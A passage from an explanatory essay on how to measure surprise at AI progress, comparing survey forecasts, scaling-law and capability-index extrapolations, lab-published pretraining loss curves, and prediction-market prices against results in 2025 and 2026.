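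Cotra had a similar experience despite having come third in the AI Digest survey. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) looks back at a forecast from 14 January of the length of tasks that AI completes half the time. Its median prediction was a rise from about five hours to 24 by the end of 2026. By early March, the estimate for the leading model was already about 12 hours. This didn't contradict the forecast, and the estimate was uncertain (5.3 to 66 hours) because METR's test had few tasks long enough to tell the best models apart. But Cotra was surprised by how much of the year's expected progress had apparently happened in a few weeks.

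The panel has also shown how much such surprises change people's views. In mid-2025 and again in spring 2026, it asked how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-level scale, with credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. Among people who answered both times, the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06, while the public's barely changed. By spring 2026, the superforecasters were no longer always more cautious than the experts. They expected AI to handle eight-hour tasks with 80% reliability by 2028, two years earlier than the experts did.

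### Mathematics in 2026

The largest gap between forecasts and results came in mathematics. The Millennium Prize problems are seven famous questions, each with a million-dollar reward for its solution. *LEAP's Wave 2 (2025)* records that 277 experts answered the panel's second round of questions in August and September 2025. The round included a question on the probability that AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize problem. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (2025)* reports that the median expert gave a 60% chance by 2040, while the most optimistic quarter gave at least 81% and the most pessimistic quarter 30% or less. In September 2026, OpenAI announced an AI solution to one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow.

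AI researchers had expected such a result much later. AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed people who publish at leading AI conferences several times since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the 2023 round. Over 1,000 researchers answered the next round, in December 2024. Their median date for AI solving an open problem of Millennium Prize rank was about 2054, according to *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). The result came about 28 years before that date.

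A median date doesn't show how surprised anybody should be, because it doesn't specify how much probability the forecaster gave to the next few years. Suppose a researcher in December 2024 gave a 50% chance of success within 30 years. If the chance was the same every year, the probability of success by September 2026 was about 4%, or 4.7 bits of surprisal. Another researcher with the same median might have thought a very early result much less likely. If the logarithm of the waiting time was normally distributed, with a two-in-three chance of a wait between 11 and 82 years, the probability of success by September 2026 was about 0.2%, or 8.8 bits.

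The survey's organizers face a similar problem. They ask respondents for a few pairs of years and probabilities, fit a curve to each person's answers, and combine the curves. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) examines the judgments involved in fitting and combining the curves. When measuring surprise at a 2026 result, those judgments would matter most at the early end of a curve.

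Todd, who writes about AI and joined the expert panel in August 2025, had given the result a 7% chance of happening by December 2027, which corresponds to 3.8 bits of surprise. He had expected AI to score 32% by the end of 2026 on FrontierMath, whose problems have known answers. Scores reached 40% a year early and 94% by September 2026. He had also thought there might be a wide gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having an original idea. Todd writes that by October 2026 AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

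His FrontierMath forecast was higher than those of most panelists, but about eight months earlier the AI Digest's respondents had been even more optimistic, with a median forecast of 40% for the end of 2025. Their starting point may explain some of the difference. They saw OpenAI's own figure for o3, about 25%, whereas the best score in Epoch AI's tests of that model was 18.7%. Anyone who started from the lower figure would have had to predict a larger gain to reach the same forecast.

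Todd names Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, as one of the few who predicted this kind of progress in July 2025, and says the AI critic Gary Marcus called the prediction "pure fantasy". Schmidt deserves credit for a correct prediction, but there are so many public predictions about AI that someone was likely to make this one.

### Forecasts that were too high

Todd concluded that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI most over the previous 18 months, that experts did somewhat better, and that company leaders were slightly too optimistic. He selected the questions himself, and his own forecasts were among those he scored. More importantly, he did the scoring in October, when many of the forecasts ran to the end of December. A forecast of the year's best score can be shown to be too low as early as July, but it can't be shown to be too high until the year ends. Scoring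 in October rather than January therefore tends to make underestimates a larger share of the errors found. The panel's blog posts have the same bias, because they single out forecasts that actual results have already exceeded.

Todd acknowledges that one of his forecasts may prove too high. He predicted that leading AI companies would reach $225 billion in yearly revenue by the end of 2026. Superforecasters had expected $90 billion for OpenAI and Anthropic, which the two companies passed by July.

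Company leaders were sometimes more than slightly too optimistic. In December 2024 Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, said it was increasingly likely that AI would surpass any single human's intelligence by the end of 2025. Todd's rule of thumb is that what the leaders promised within six months tended to arrive in six to 18 months, which is a large error for anyone planning a year's work around the promise.

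Some forecasts also overestimated AI progress on work outside benchmarks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares published forecasts with data from inside OpenAI and Google on how long a task their AI systems can complete with 80% reliability. Task lengths extrapolated from METR's measurements were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. For *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of very rapid progress, the ratios were 111 and 114.

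Naam concludes that the forecasts are badly wrong. That is true if they are read as predictions about everyday research, which is messier than a benchmark task and harder to score, but it doesn't make them wrong about the benchmarks. Todd rates *AI 2027* as one of the most accurate forecasts available, with events moving 70% to 90% as fast as in the scenario, but notes that it was too low on revenue. *AI 2027* predicted that the largest AI company would have annualized revenue of $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion. Whether the forecast was too high, nearly right or too low therefore depends on the outcome being measured.

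AI researchers haven't always underestimated progress either. A 2016 survey asked them about 32 milestones, and Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly*, written after ChatGPT's release had amazed the press, judged their predictions "just right" overall, though it says that deciding which milestones AI has passed is difficult and partly subjective. If the judgment is fair, the experts' predictions had held up well before their large miss in mathematics.

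### Faults in the asking

Some of these errors came from the questions. The AI Digest survey gave a starting figure of $4.7 billion for AI companies' revenue, but the OpenAI portion was from August 2024. By December, OpenAI and Anthropic's combined figure was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents reasoned that revenue would double or triple, so Epoch AI estimates that a current figure would have led them to forecast at most $19.2 billion, reducing their error by about a fifth. The rest of the error was a real surprise, since revenue grew almost fivefold.

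For SWE-bench, the survey first showed a baseline score of 55% and didn't change it to 71.7% until several weeks later. Some respondents reasoned from the old number, which should have made the forecasts too low, but the median was still too high. We can infer from an outdated baseline which way it probably pushed an answer, but it isn't necessarily the main reason the answer was wrong.

Benchmarks can also change after people have made their forecasts. OSWorld's maintainers altered most of its tasks in July 2025, and about a tenth of the tasks use live data from the web, so the 72.6% score at the end of the year was partly on a different test from the one people had made forecasts about. Some respondents also made errors unrelated to benchmark changes by forecasting RE-Bench scores above 1.82, which Epoch AI estimates is the highest possible average.

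The expert panel made a subtler mistake in its first report, which stated that the average expert gave a 23% chance to "rapid" AI progress by 2030. The panel had described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios and asked experts what *share of panelists* would pick each one in 2030 as the best match for what had happened, which is different from the probability of each scenario. Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a 20% chance, and expects 85% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 15% to choose it if it doesn't. The expected share is 0.2 × 0.85 + 0.8 × 0.15 = 0.29, so reading the answer as a probability would put this expert's forecast at 29% instead of 20%.

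The right answer also depends on the scoring rule. The panel penalizes the squared error, which makes 29% the best answer. If it penalized the absolute error, the same expert would do best by answering 15%. Few people are likely to work this out during a long survey, and at least one superforecaster later admitted misreading the question.

The institute chose this wording because no agreed test exists for whether progress has been rapid, while anyone can count the panel's votes in 2030 and score the forecasts. But the question then measures both what people expect of AI and what they expect of their fellow panelists. Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"*, separately objected to the choice of scenarios. Even the slow scenario includes household robots that can make coffee and load a dishwasher. This leaves no suitable option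 for someone who expects less, and may lead others to treat such robots as the minimum.

In November 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute corrected its report to say that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. Another dispute followed in February 2026, when Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* objected that a summary of a later wave had made superforecasters sound more "bullish" about AI than the full report did. Neither dispute affects the panel's forecasts of benchmark scores, for which respondents only had to give a number that anyone can later check.

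## Can an extrapolated trend stand in for expectations?

Many of the errors in the surveys came from the people answering or from the questions. A curve fitted to past results avoids both problems. Anyone with the same data and formula will get the same forecast, and can recalculate it later instead of relying on memory. If "unexpected" meant "far from the fitted curve", people could settle arguments about surprise by calculation.

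Somebody still has to choose the data, the formula and the date of the fit. In 2026, well-informed people made these choices differently and reached very different conclusions about the same models.

### From small runs to a large one

The most reliable curves in AI are scaling laws for pretraining loss. To fit one, a team trains several small models in the same way, giving each more computation than the last, and records each model's loss on text it did not see in training. A common estimate of the computation is six operations per parameter per token, so a model with 1 billion parameters and 20 billion training tokens takes about 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, give a common formula for the loss *L* at computation *C*:

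> L(C) = c / C^γ + h

The constant *h* is the loss that would remain however large the model became, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The other two constants determine how far above *h* the small models' losses start and how quickly the losses of larger models approach it. If the team subtracts *h* from each loss and takes logarithms of the remainder and of the computation, the points should lie on a straight line. The team extends that line to the computation planned for the large run and converts the result back into a loss.

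The floor is hard to estimate from small models. In this invented example, two curves fit three small runs almost equally well:

| Computation | Loss with no floor | Loss with a floor of 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁹ | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 10²⁰ | 2.70 | 2.70 |
| 10²¹ | 2.43 | 2.46 |
| 10²⁴ (forecast) | 1.77 | 1.99 |

Ten times more computation multiplies the whole loss by 0.9 on the first curve, and the part above the floor by 0.8 on the second. The curves differ by 0.03 at the largest of the small runs, which noise could easily hide if the team trained one model of each size. With a thousand times more computation, they differ by 0.22.

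The forecast also depends on the large run following the same recipe as the small ones. As Ruan and colleagues point out, each family of models has its own constants. Researchers often have only three to five models from a family to use in estimating them.

### From loss to a task score

Hardly anyone outside a lab cares whether the loss will be 1.77 or 1.99, so the team needs a second curve to convert loss into a score on some task. This curve is usually S-shaped, because scores can't fall below zero or rise above 100%:

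> score = 1 / (1 + e^(k(L − m)))

Here *m* is the loss at which a model gets half the answers right, and *k* determines how steep the curve is. If *m* is 1.9 and *k* is 10, a loss of 1.77 gives a score of 79% and a loss of 1.99 gives 29%. Two analysts who agree on every measurement from the small runs could still differ this much in the score they predict for the large one.

They would also have trouble finding *m* and *k*. The largest of the small models would score about 0.5% on this task, which is barely distinguishable from zero on a test with a few hundred questions. They would therefore have to fit the second curve using other companies' models, an easier version of the task, or a finer metric of the kind Schaeffer and colleagues used to smooth out sudden jumps. Later training then changes the score again, often by a lot, without changing the pretraining loss that the forecast started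 from.

### How well the forecasts have done

Forecasts of task performance often fail. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reanalyzed existing data and found that task performance closely followed a linear scaling law in only 39% of cases. Seemingly harmless changes to the experimental setup could alter the trend completely. A different curve might fit some of the other 61%, but a forecaster would have to know in advance which curve to use.

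Forecasts do much better when the training data stay the same. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) describes a finding by Mayilvahanan and others that pretraining loss corresponds to capability when the pretraining data are fixed, even if models differ in size, architecture or the way they split text into tokens. *Predict before you train* (2026) reports a similar result from particle physics, based on 136 models used to fit a scaling law and five frontier models left out of the fit. After further training on two physics tasks, the models with lower pretraining loss were better at rejecting background events. A physicist could therefore estimate in advance how much computing a given level of performance would require. The paper limits this claim to one family of models and to those tasks, and warns that loss alone may not predict performance on new physics questions.

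AI companies rarely meet these conditions, because they change their data and methods from one model to the next. Ruan and colleagues tried to get around this by analyzing the benchmark scores of 77 pretrained models from 21 families. Three combined scores accounted for about 97% of the differences between models. The first, which they interpret as general capability, accounted for nearly 80%. Within a family, it rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of computation, though families differed in how much capability they got from the same computation. The researchers then fitted S-shaped curves to predict performance on harder tasks from the combined scores. They report that curves fitted only to models weaker than GPT-3.5 precisely predicted how well GPT-4 would perform as an agent.

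This was a real test of the curve, but GPT-4 had been public for over a year, so its results could have influenced Ruan and colleagues' choice of method. The prediction also required GPT-4's scores on easier benchmarks, which nobody has until the model exists. Ruan and colleagues dealt with the first problem by registering their fitted curves and committing to check them against future models. OpenAI had earlier registered some predictions for GPT-4 before it finished training the model. The second problem remains, because forecasting a model's performance before anyone trains it also requires guessing how much computation its makers will use and how efficiently they will use it.

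In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) estimated the score on each of six benchmarks that 98% of models stay at or below after later training, given their pretraining computation. They fitted this boundary to open models from one period and tested it on models from the next three months. At 10²⁴ operations, the estimated boundary was 83% on a test of following instructions and 54% on the hardest problems in MATH.

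On four of the six benchmarks, the share of new models at or below the boundary was within two percentage points of the intended 98%. The main exception was MATH, where too many new models scored above the boundary in the earliest test. Being within two points doesn't by itself show that a boundary is accurate, because one set far too high would have every model below it and still be only two points off. Zhang and colleagues also used a scoring rule that penalizes boundaries for being too high. Under this rule, their curve's average penalty for new models was about a fifth lower than that of a flat line that did not vary with computation.

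They restricted these tests to amounts of computation that the old models had already covered, to avoid extrapolation. The results suggest that a curve will usually hold for next quarter's models of familiar sizes, but a lab about to train its largest model yet needs a forecast outside that range. The curve's failure on mathematics also matters because later training adds more there. Zhang and colleagues found that pretrained models already come close to the boundary on tests of knowledge but fall far short of it on mathematics and following instructions, where later training makes a larger difference. A forecast based on pretraining is therefore likely to be weakest for the skills that companies are working hardest to improve after pretraining.

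### Two slopes for one index

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index scores models on a scale that puts Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Anyone can extrapolate the index by plotting the best score against time and extending the line, which gives what Epoch AI calls a "naive forecast".

The trend has already changed once. Epoch AI found that growth in the best score sped up by 90% in April 2024, around the time reasoning models appeared and labs began to focus more on reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful outputs. Growth in METR's measure of task length sped up by 40% that October. Epoch AI compared four measures of progress and found strong evidence of acceleration in three.

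Claude Fable 5.2's score of 174 looks very different depending on whether the extrapolation uses the rate before the bend or after it. If the recent rate is 14 points a year, the rate before the bend was about 7.4. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* cites a higher Epoch AI estimate for the recent trend, 16.6 points a year. The table extends each rate from Gemini 3 Pro's score of about 154, the best in November 2025.

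| Assumed rate | Predicted best score on 9 November 2026 | Lead of Claude Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 7.4 points a year | 161 | 21 months |
| 14 points a year | 168 | 5 months |
| 16.6 points a year | 170 | 3 months |

The starting score is uncertain too. Epoch AI's interval for Gemini 3 Pro ran from 151.5 to 158.4, and at 14 points a year this range alone means Fable 5.2's lead could be between two and eight months. Epoch AI later changed its scoring method, which adds slightly to the uncertainty.

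A simpler calculation compares Fable 5.2 with the previous record, 169, set by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Fable 5.2 beat it by five points, or a little over four months of progress at 14 points a year. This gap between records shows that Fable 5.2 was ahead of trend only if GPT-6 Astra was on the trend line and came out less than about four months earlier.

The slower rate was reasonable to use in April 2024, though it would have been a mistake in November 2026. In Epoch AI's table, the record had risen only from 125.8 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 127.2 for a version of GPT-4 Turbo in April 2024, so someone who looked at that year alone would have expected even slower progress. At the slower rate of 7.4 points a year, the record in August 2025 would have been about 137. A forecaster who had predicted that would have had good reason to be astonished when GPT-5 scored 150. Nobody could have fitted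 the faster line in April 2024, because the models it was based on didn't exist yet. A claim that a model is "ahead of trend" therefore has to include the date of the fit, just as a claim about a person's surprise has to include when they held the expectation.

### The Mythos Preview jump

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, announced on 7 April 2026, set off an argument about where the line had bent again, or whether it had bent at all. Anthropic uses its own version of the index, which includes internal benchmarks, so its scores don't exactly match Epoch AI's. It published slopes for more than one possible break:

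| Break placed at | Points a year before | Points a year after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.3 |

Only two months separate Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, so the 67.4 mostly reflects a single model's score, and few people would extend it for a year. The first row has a weakness too. Placing the break at Opus 4.5 treats the months before Mythos Preview as part of an acceleration that hardly anyone noticed until Mythos Preview appeared.

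Nine days later, Anthropic announced Opus 4.7. Its system card, a document describing the model's tests, fits a line to eight earlier models, ending with Opus 4.6. The line rises 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above it, which is about five months ahead. Opus 4.7 was 1.0 point above it, which is less than a month ahead and within the error bars.

Anthropic's reading was that Opus 4.7 scored lower than Mythos Preview and so didn't advance the frontier, which means its score has no effect on the frontier's slope. That is a narrower claim than saying Mythos Preview was a one-off, perhaps because it was a larger model. The April results should have surprised someone who had forecast the best score of any Anthropic model, but there was almost no surprise for someone who had forecast only the next Opus model. The nine days after Mythos Preview was announced were also too short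 for it to have sped up work on Opus 4.7, although Anthropic's staff may have been using it earlier.

The two readings lead to different forecasts. If Mythos Preview was a single jump, the score should keep rising at about 13.6 points a year from a higher starting point. If the slope changed to 28.8 points a year, the score should be about 15 points higher than that after another year. By November METR had seen enough later models, including unreleased ones, to estimate that Anthropic's progress was about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the interval as roughly 1.3 to 3 times. The estimate is evidence against a jump with no change in slope, but the bottom of the interval is only a modest acceleration.

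dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, a page of comments on the forum LessWrong, had a Claude model redraw METR's graph with other lines. A jump at Mythos Preview, followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one, matched the points quite well. When dprkay left out the Mythos models, the recent Opus models rose by 34.8 points a year, compared with 27 to 29 for the Mythos line. The two lines would soon cross, so at least one of them has to bend. dprkay's tentative conclusion is that progress was about 1.5 times as fast for much of 2026 and only recently reached twice the old rate. The post also allows that the pattern could be noise, because the error bars are large. Another of its suggestions is that the index may tend to produce straight lines, because people write new benchmarks in response to what models can already do.

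A curve usually has the advantage that anyone can repeat the calculation. Because Anthropic redacted parts of the METR assessment, outsiders can do that here only for the published graph.

A different choice of models changes the explanation as well as the slope. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist (2024), in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of comments that began that year and continued into 2026, separates the frontier by company. nostalgebraist attributes the 2024 bend to OpenAI, whose models improved faster and then held the record long enough that "the frontier trend" was really OpenAI's trend. Anthropic's models showed no bend in 2024 but had one of similar size in late 2025. Many people attribute Anthropic's acceleration to AI helping with research, but nostalgebraist asks whether it is just the gain from reinforcement learning arriving later. METR thinks that AI's help probably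 accounts for most of it. Separating the companies can't decide between these explanations, because both predict a bend in late 2025, but it shows that some observers may have been surprised by the second bend only because they were following the wrong trend line.

Extending Anthropic's own recent trend even reverses the conclusion about Fable 5.2. Claude Opus 4.5 scored about 150 on Epoch AI's index in November 2025. At 29 points a year, an Anthropic model should have reached about 178 by 9 November 2026, which would put Fable 5.2 about seven weeks behind trend. The comparison is rough because the 29-point rate comes from Anthropic's version of the index, but models get similar scores on both versions. For example, OpenAI's o3 scores 149 on Anthropic's and 147 on Epoch AI's.

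### The loss curves of late 2026

Until November 2026, outsiders had to infer how well the leading labs' pretraining was going. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's losses since GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). He argued that developers should compare their progress on this measure and use it in shared safety standards.

Pretraining loss is an average surprisal, with the model as the observer and the next token as the outcome. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists log-perplexities of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, GPT-3.5's average uncertainty about the next token was equivalent to a choice among about 2.7 equally likely options, and the third model's to a choice among about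 2.1.

OpenAI measured the loss (log-perplexity) of 13 models on the same set of its own code, which it had kept out of training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), a METR analysis, fits two straight lines to the published losses, leaving out OpenAI's unreleased internal model. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. A fall from 0.90 to 0.76 would take more than six years at the earlier rate and 11 months at the later one. The ratio depends on the fit, and Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR's range is about four to ten.

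Anyone who had extended OpenAI's line through 2025 would have been badly wrong about 2026. However, *gw's Shortform* (2026) argues that public information largely explains the drop. OpenAI was widely believed to have failed to scale up its pretraining for two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, had also described a model from around March 2026 as the result of two years of research coming together at once. A forecaster who knew this might have expected a sharp fall once the problems were solved. gw doesn't claim to know that this happened, and wrote the explanation after seeing the graph. Hindsight bias makes such explanations look more obvious than they were. To know whether the information was enough to predict the drop, we would need a forecast someone made from it in 2025.

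The shape of the curve might also be partly an artifact. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports this concern from the philosopher Toby Ord and doubts it, but notes that OpenAI acknowledges having little held-out data. OpenAI also changed how its models split text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the published figures may not correct for this. Ord also pointed out that newer models train more on code, which could make them look better than they are on a test that uses code. Ivanov's results suggest that this matters less than one might expect. Across 19 open models, perplexities on code, web text and a mixture of other material were strongly correlated, and the choice of text made little difference to Ivanov's main result.

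### Nearly the same loss, very different scores

On 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer published the company's own curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) agrees that loss is an excellent research tool and can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he stresses that loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. Kaplan's figures, reported in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), show how much this measure leaves out. The scores are on Anthropic's version of the index.

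| Model | Pretraining loss | Index score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Nearly equal for all three Sonnets | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | Nearly equal for all three Sonnets | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Nearly equal for all three Sonnets | 140 |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A forecaster who knew only the models' losses would have expected o3 to be about as capable as GPT-4o, but o3 scored 22 points higher, which is more than a year and a half of progress at 14 points a year. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of this gain to reinforcement learning. The same forecaster would also have expected GPT-4.5 to beat o3, but GPT-4.5 scored 12 points lower. Each company measures loss on its own data, so the losses of Claude and GPT models can't be compared directly.

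Between 2023 and 2025, OpenAI's loss would have been a poor guide to the progress its users saw. Mowshowitz observes that loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart. GPT-4 scored 126 on Epoch AI's index, and GPT-5.2 scored 152.

In 2026 the error would have gone the other way. OpenAI's loss suddenly fell much faster, but according to Techkoll, neither Epoch AI's index nor a similar one from METR shows a matching break. METR researchers write that one might expect such a break, because loss probably reflects at least some aspects of intelligence. They suggest that models also differ in how well they use extra output tokens, such as reasoning written before an answer, and that using them better can raise benchmark scores even if loss barely changes. OpenAI may have relied on these two sources of progress to different degrees over time, so the index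 could keep rising steadily while its causes changed. METR offers this only as a possible explanation, in a research note that it reviews less thoroughly than its reports. Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear, partly because its loss had been falling more steadily before.

Adding the release date as a rough substitute for progress in later training can improve the forecast. Ivanov did this with the 19 open reasoning models, released between January 2025 and July 2026. A linear formula using loss and date accounted for 90% of the variation in their index scores. At the same loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, with a 95% interval from 4.8 to 9.0. That was about half the rate at which the best open models were improving overall.

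This formula describes models that already existed, and Ivanov is unsure whether it applies to the closed models of the leading labs. Kaplan's figures give a reason for doubt. Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet have nearly the same loss, but they came out eight months apart and differ by 10 points, or about 15 points a year. From GPT-4o to o3, the rate was about 24 points a year. Both pairs span the period when reasoning models arrived, so these rates may be unusually high. Still, a forecaster who had added 6.9 points a year for later training would have greatly underestimated o3.

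Even with a perfect forecast of loss, we wouldn't know which skills a model will have. Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who said in response to OpenAI's graph that nobody had predicted which skills would appear at which loss. Nobody could check every prediction ever made. In the surveys, people did forecast dates for some of these skills, but few outsiders could have connected the skills to losses that OpenAI had kept private. According to overfeed.news, Pachocki has now made a partial forecast of this kind, that we should expect "further transformative capabilities" at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70. From 0.76, OpenAI would reach the middle of that range in about five months at the 2026 rate and in about three years at the earlier one. Because the forecast includes no specific capability, it would be hard to show that it had failed.

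People inside a lab also see the points on these curves before everyone else. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that Anthropic's curve includes three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026, the last of which scored well above Fable 5.2. The public trend line includes none of them. The report also quotes Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, as saying that people often overestimate the computation behind its models. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ operations each, often far less. An outsider who guessed a higher figure and put it into a scaling law would have used the wrong input, even if the law fitted well.

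## Can prediction markets or AI forecasters supply the expectation?

A fitted curve uses only the points somebody chose to plot. Traders in a prediction market can also use rumors, a company's remarks about its next model, or the curve itself. Their bets combine into one price that anyone can look up later, and the exchange timestamps every trade, so nobody can change the price history in hindsight. Asterisk quotes Vitalik Buterin, the creator of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, as saying that the exchange Polymarket is a betting site for bettors and a news site for people who only read the charts.

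### From a price to a probability

A prediction market contract usually pays $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. Someone who gives the event a 30% chance values the contract at 30 cents and will buy it for 22. Such purchases push the price up until buyers no longer find it cheap, so people usually read a price of 22 cents as a probability of 22%.

This reading is approximate. At 5% interest, a guaranteed dollar in three years is worth 86 cents today, so prices for distant events can be too low unless the exchange pays interest. Some sites, such as Manifold, use play money, and Metaculus collects forecasts without trading.

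Finance already measures surprise against a public expectation. Before a company announces its quarterly profit, analysts publish forecasts, and the average is called the consensus. If the consensus is $1.00 a share and the company announces $1.10, the surprise is 10 cents. Dividing the surprise by the typical size of past forecast errors shows whether it is large. Similarly, economists compare a central bank's interest-rate decision with the rate implied by futures prices just beforehand.

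This works because the announcements follow a schedule, everyone agrees which number counts, and many people forecast it. Few AI milestones meet these conditions. The International Mathematical Olympiad comes close, since it takes place every July and has a fixed marking scheme. Even when these conditions are met, companies can talk analysts down to a figure they expect to beat, and an AI lab could do the same by hinting at modest results.

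### Olympiad gold in 2025

Manifold's *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad (IMO)* asked whether an AI would reach a gold-medal score in 2025 under the human time limits. OpenAI announced such a score on 19 July. The price had been falling since the spring:

| Time | Price of "yes" | Surprisal |
|---|---|---|
| Spring 2025, 142 traders so far | 69% | 0.5 bits |
| Later, 216 traders | 52% | 0.9 bits |
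| Later still, 329 traders | 43% | 1.2 bits |
| Last days before the announcement | About 26% to 40% | 1.3 to 1.9 bits |

The last row relies on what forecasters recalled soon afterwards. They also remembered odds of about 50% a week earlier, so the surprisal a month before was probably around 1 bit. Forecasts made much earlier imply a bigger surprise. Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* records that the AI researcher Paul Christiano had put the chance of gold by 2025 at less than 8%, while Eliezer Yudkowsky had put it at more than 16%. Those odds give a surprisal of over 3.6 bits for Christiano and under 2.6 for Yudkowsky.

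The surprise grew in the final week as some traders started to doubt that any lab would enter, because nobody had reported trying. If they thought there was a 60% chance that an AI could win gold and a 50% chance that a lab would try and report it in time, the price would be 30%. A reported gold would then be a surprise of 1.7 bits, of which only 0.7 would be about what AI can do.

Luck in which problems were set also mattered. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the five problems the AI systems solved were no harder than ones AI could already solve, while the sixth was much harder than anything AI had solved. The gold medal could therefore surprise traders without being much evidence of progress. Willison (2025) quotes an OpenAI account that describes the result as "a surprise even to many researchers at OpenAI".

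### The Millennium problems in 2026

OpenAI announced its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem on 8 September 2026, according to Smithsonian magazine. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had found a proof with Claude of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers.

A proof has no scheduled date, so the chance that it will arrive tomorrow is always tiny. If a forecaster gives even odds of a proof within ten years, with the same chance every year, the chance for any particular day is about one in 5,000. The surprisal is then about 12 bits whichever day the proof comes, even if the forecast was excellent. A fairer calculation uses a fixed deadline, which in the table is the end of 2026. The table converts the Metaculus forecasts to that deadline by assuming that the chance is the same every year.

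| Forecast made | Outcome | Stated forecast | Chance by end of 2026 | Surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | AI solves a Millennium problem | 39.3% before 2030 | 18% | 2.5 bits |
| June 2026 | AI solves a Millennium problem | 26.5% before 2030 | 5% | 4.4 bits |
| Summer 2026 | AI solves a Millennium problem | 5% in 2026 | 5% | 4.3 bits |
| July 2026 | Proof of the Riemann hypothesis | In the 2040s (taken as 2045) | 1.7% | 5.9 bits |
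| Just before 20 November 2026 | Proof of the Riemann hypothesis | About 2035 | 0.9% | 6.8 bits |

The first two rows come from Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024). In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) attributes the 5% in the third row to top human and AI forecasters. The Metaculus dates in the last two rows come from Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

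Between July and November, forecasters brought the expected date of a Riemann proof forward by years. The surprisal of a proof by December still went up, because only six weeks remained instead of more than five months. Mowshowitz notes that many Metaculus users don't update their forecasts, so the real expectation was probably somewhat earlier than 2035.

Markets can also show how far a result moved people's beliefs. Mowshowitz reports that the price of a contract on settling P versus NP before 2028 rose from 5% to over 50% within about a week of the Riemann announcement. P versus NP is the question of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Moving from 5% to 50% is a Bayesian surprise of 1.2 bits. Mowshowitz thinks that traders overreacted but that 5% had been too low, so some of the rise corrected an earlier underestimate. Other news that week could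 also have contributed.

### What counts as "yes"

In spring 2025, a Manifold trader pointed out that real-money markets put the chance of an AI winning Olympiad gold at 30%, while Manifold had it at 70%. Another trader replied that the real-money contracts were probably about an open-source AI. If so, the two groups of traders could have agreed about what AI could do despite the different prices. Manifold's *Will an AI publicly accessible before IMO 2025 get the gold medal* counted only an AI that the public could use before the contest. One trader there pointed out that a lab might win gold with a model it didn't release until months later.

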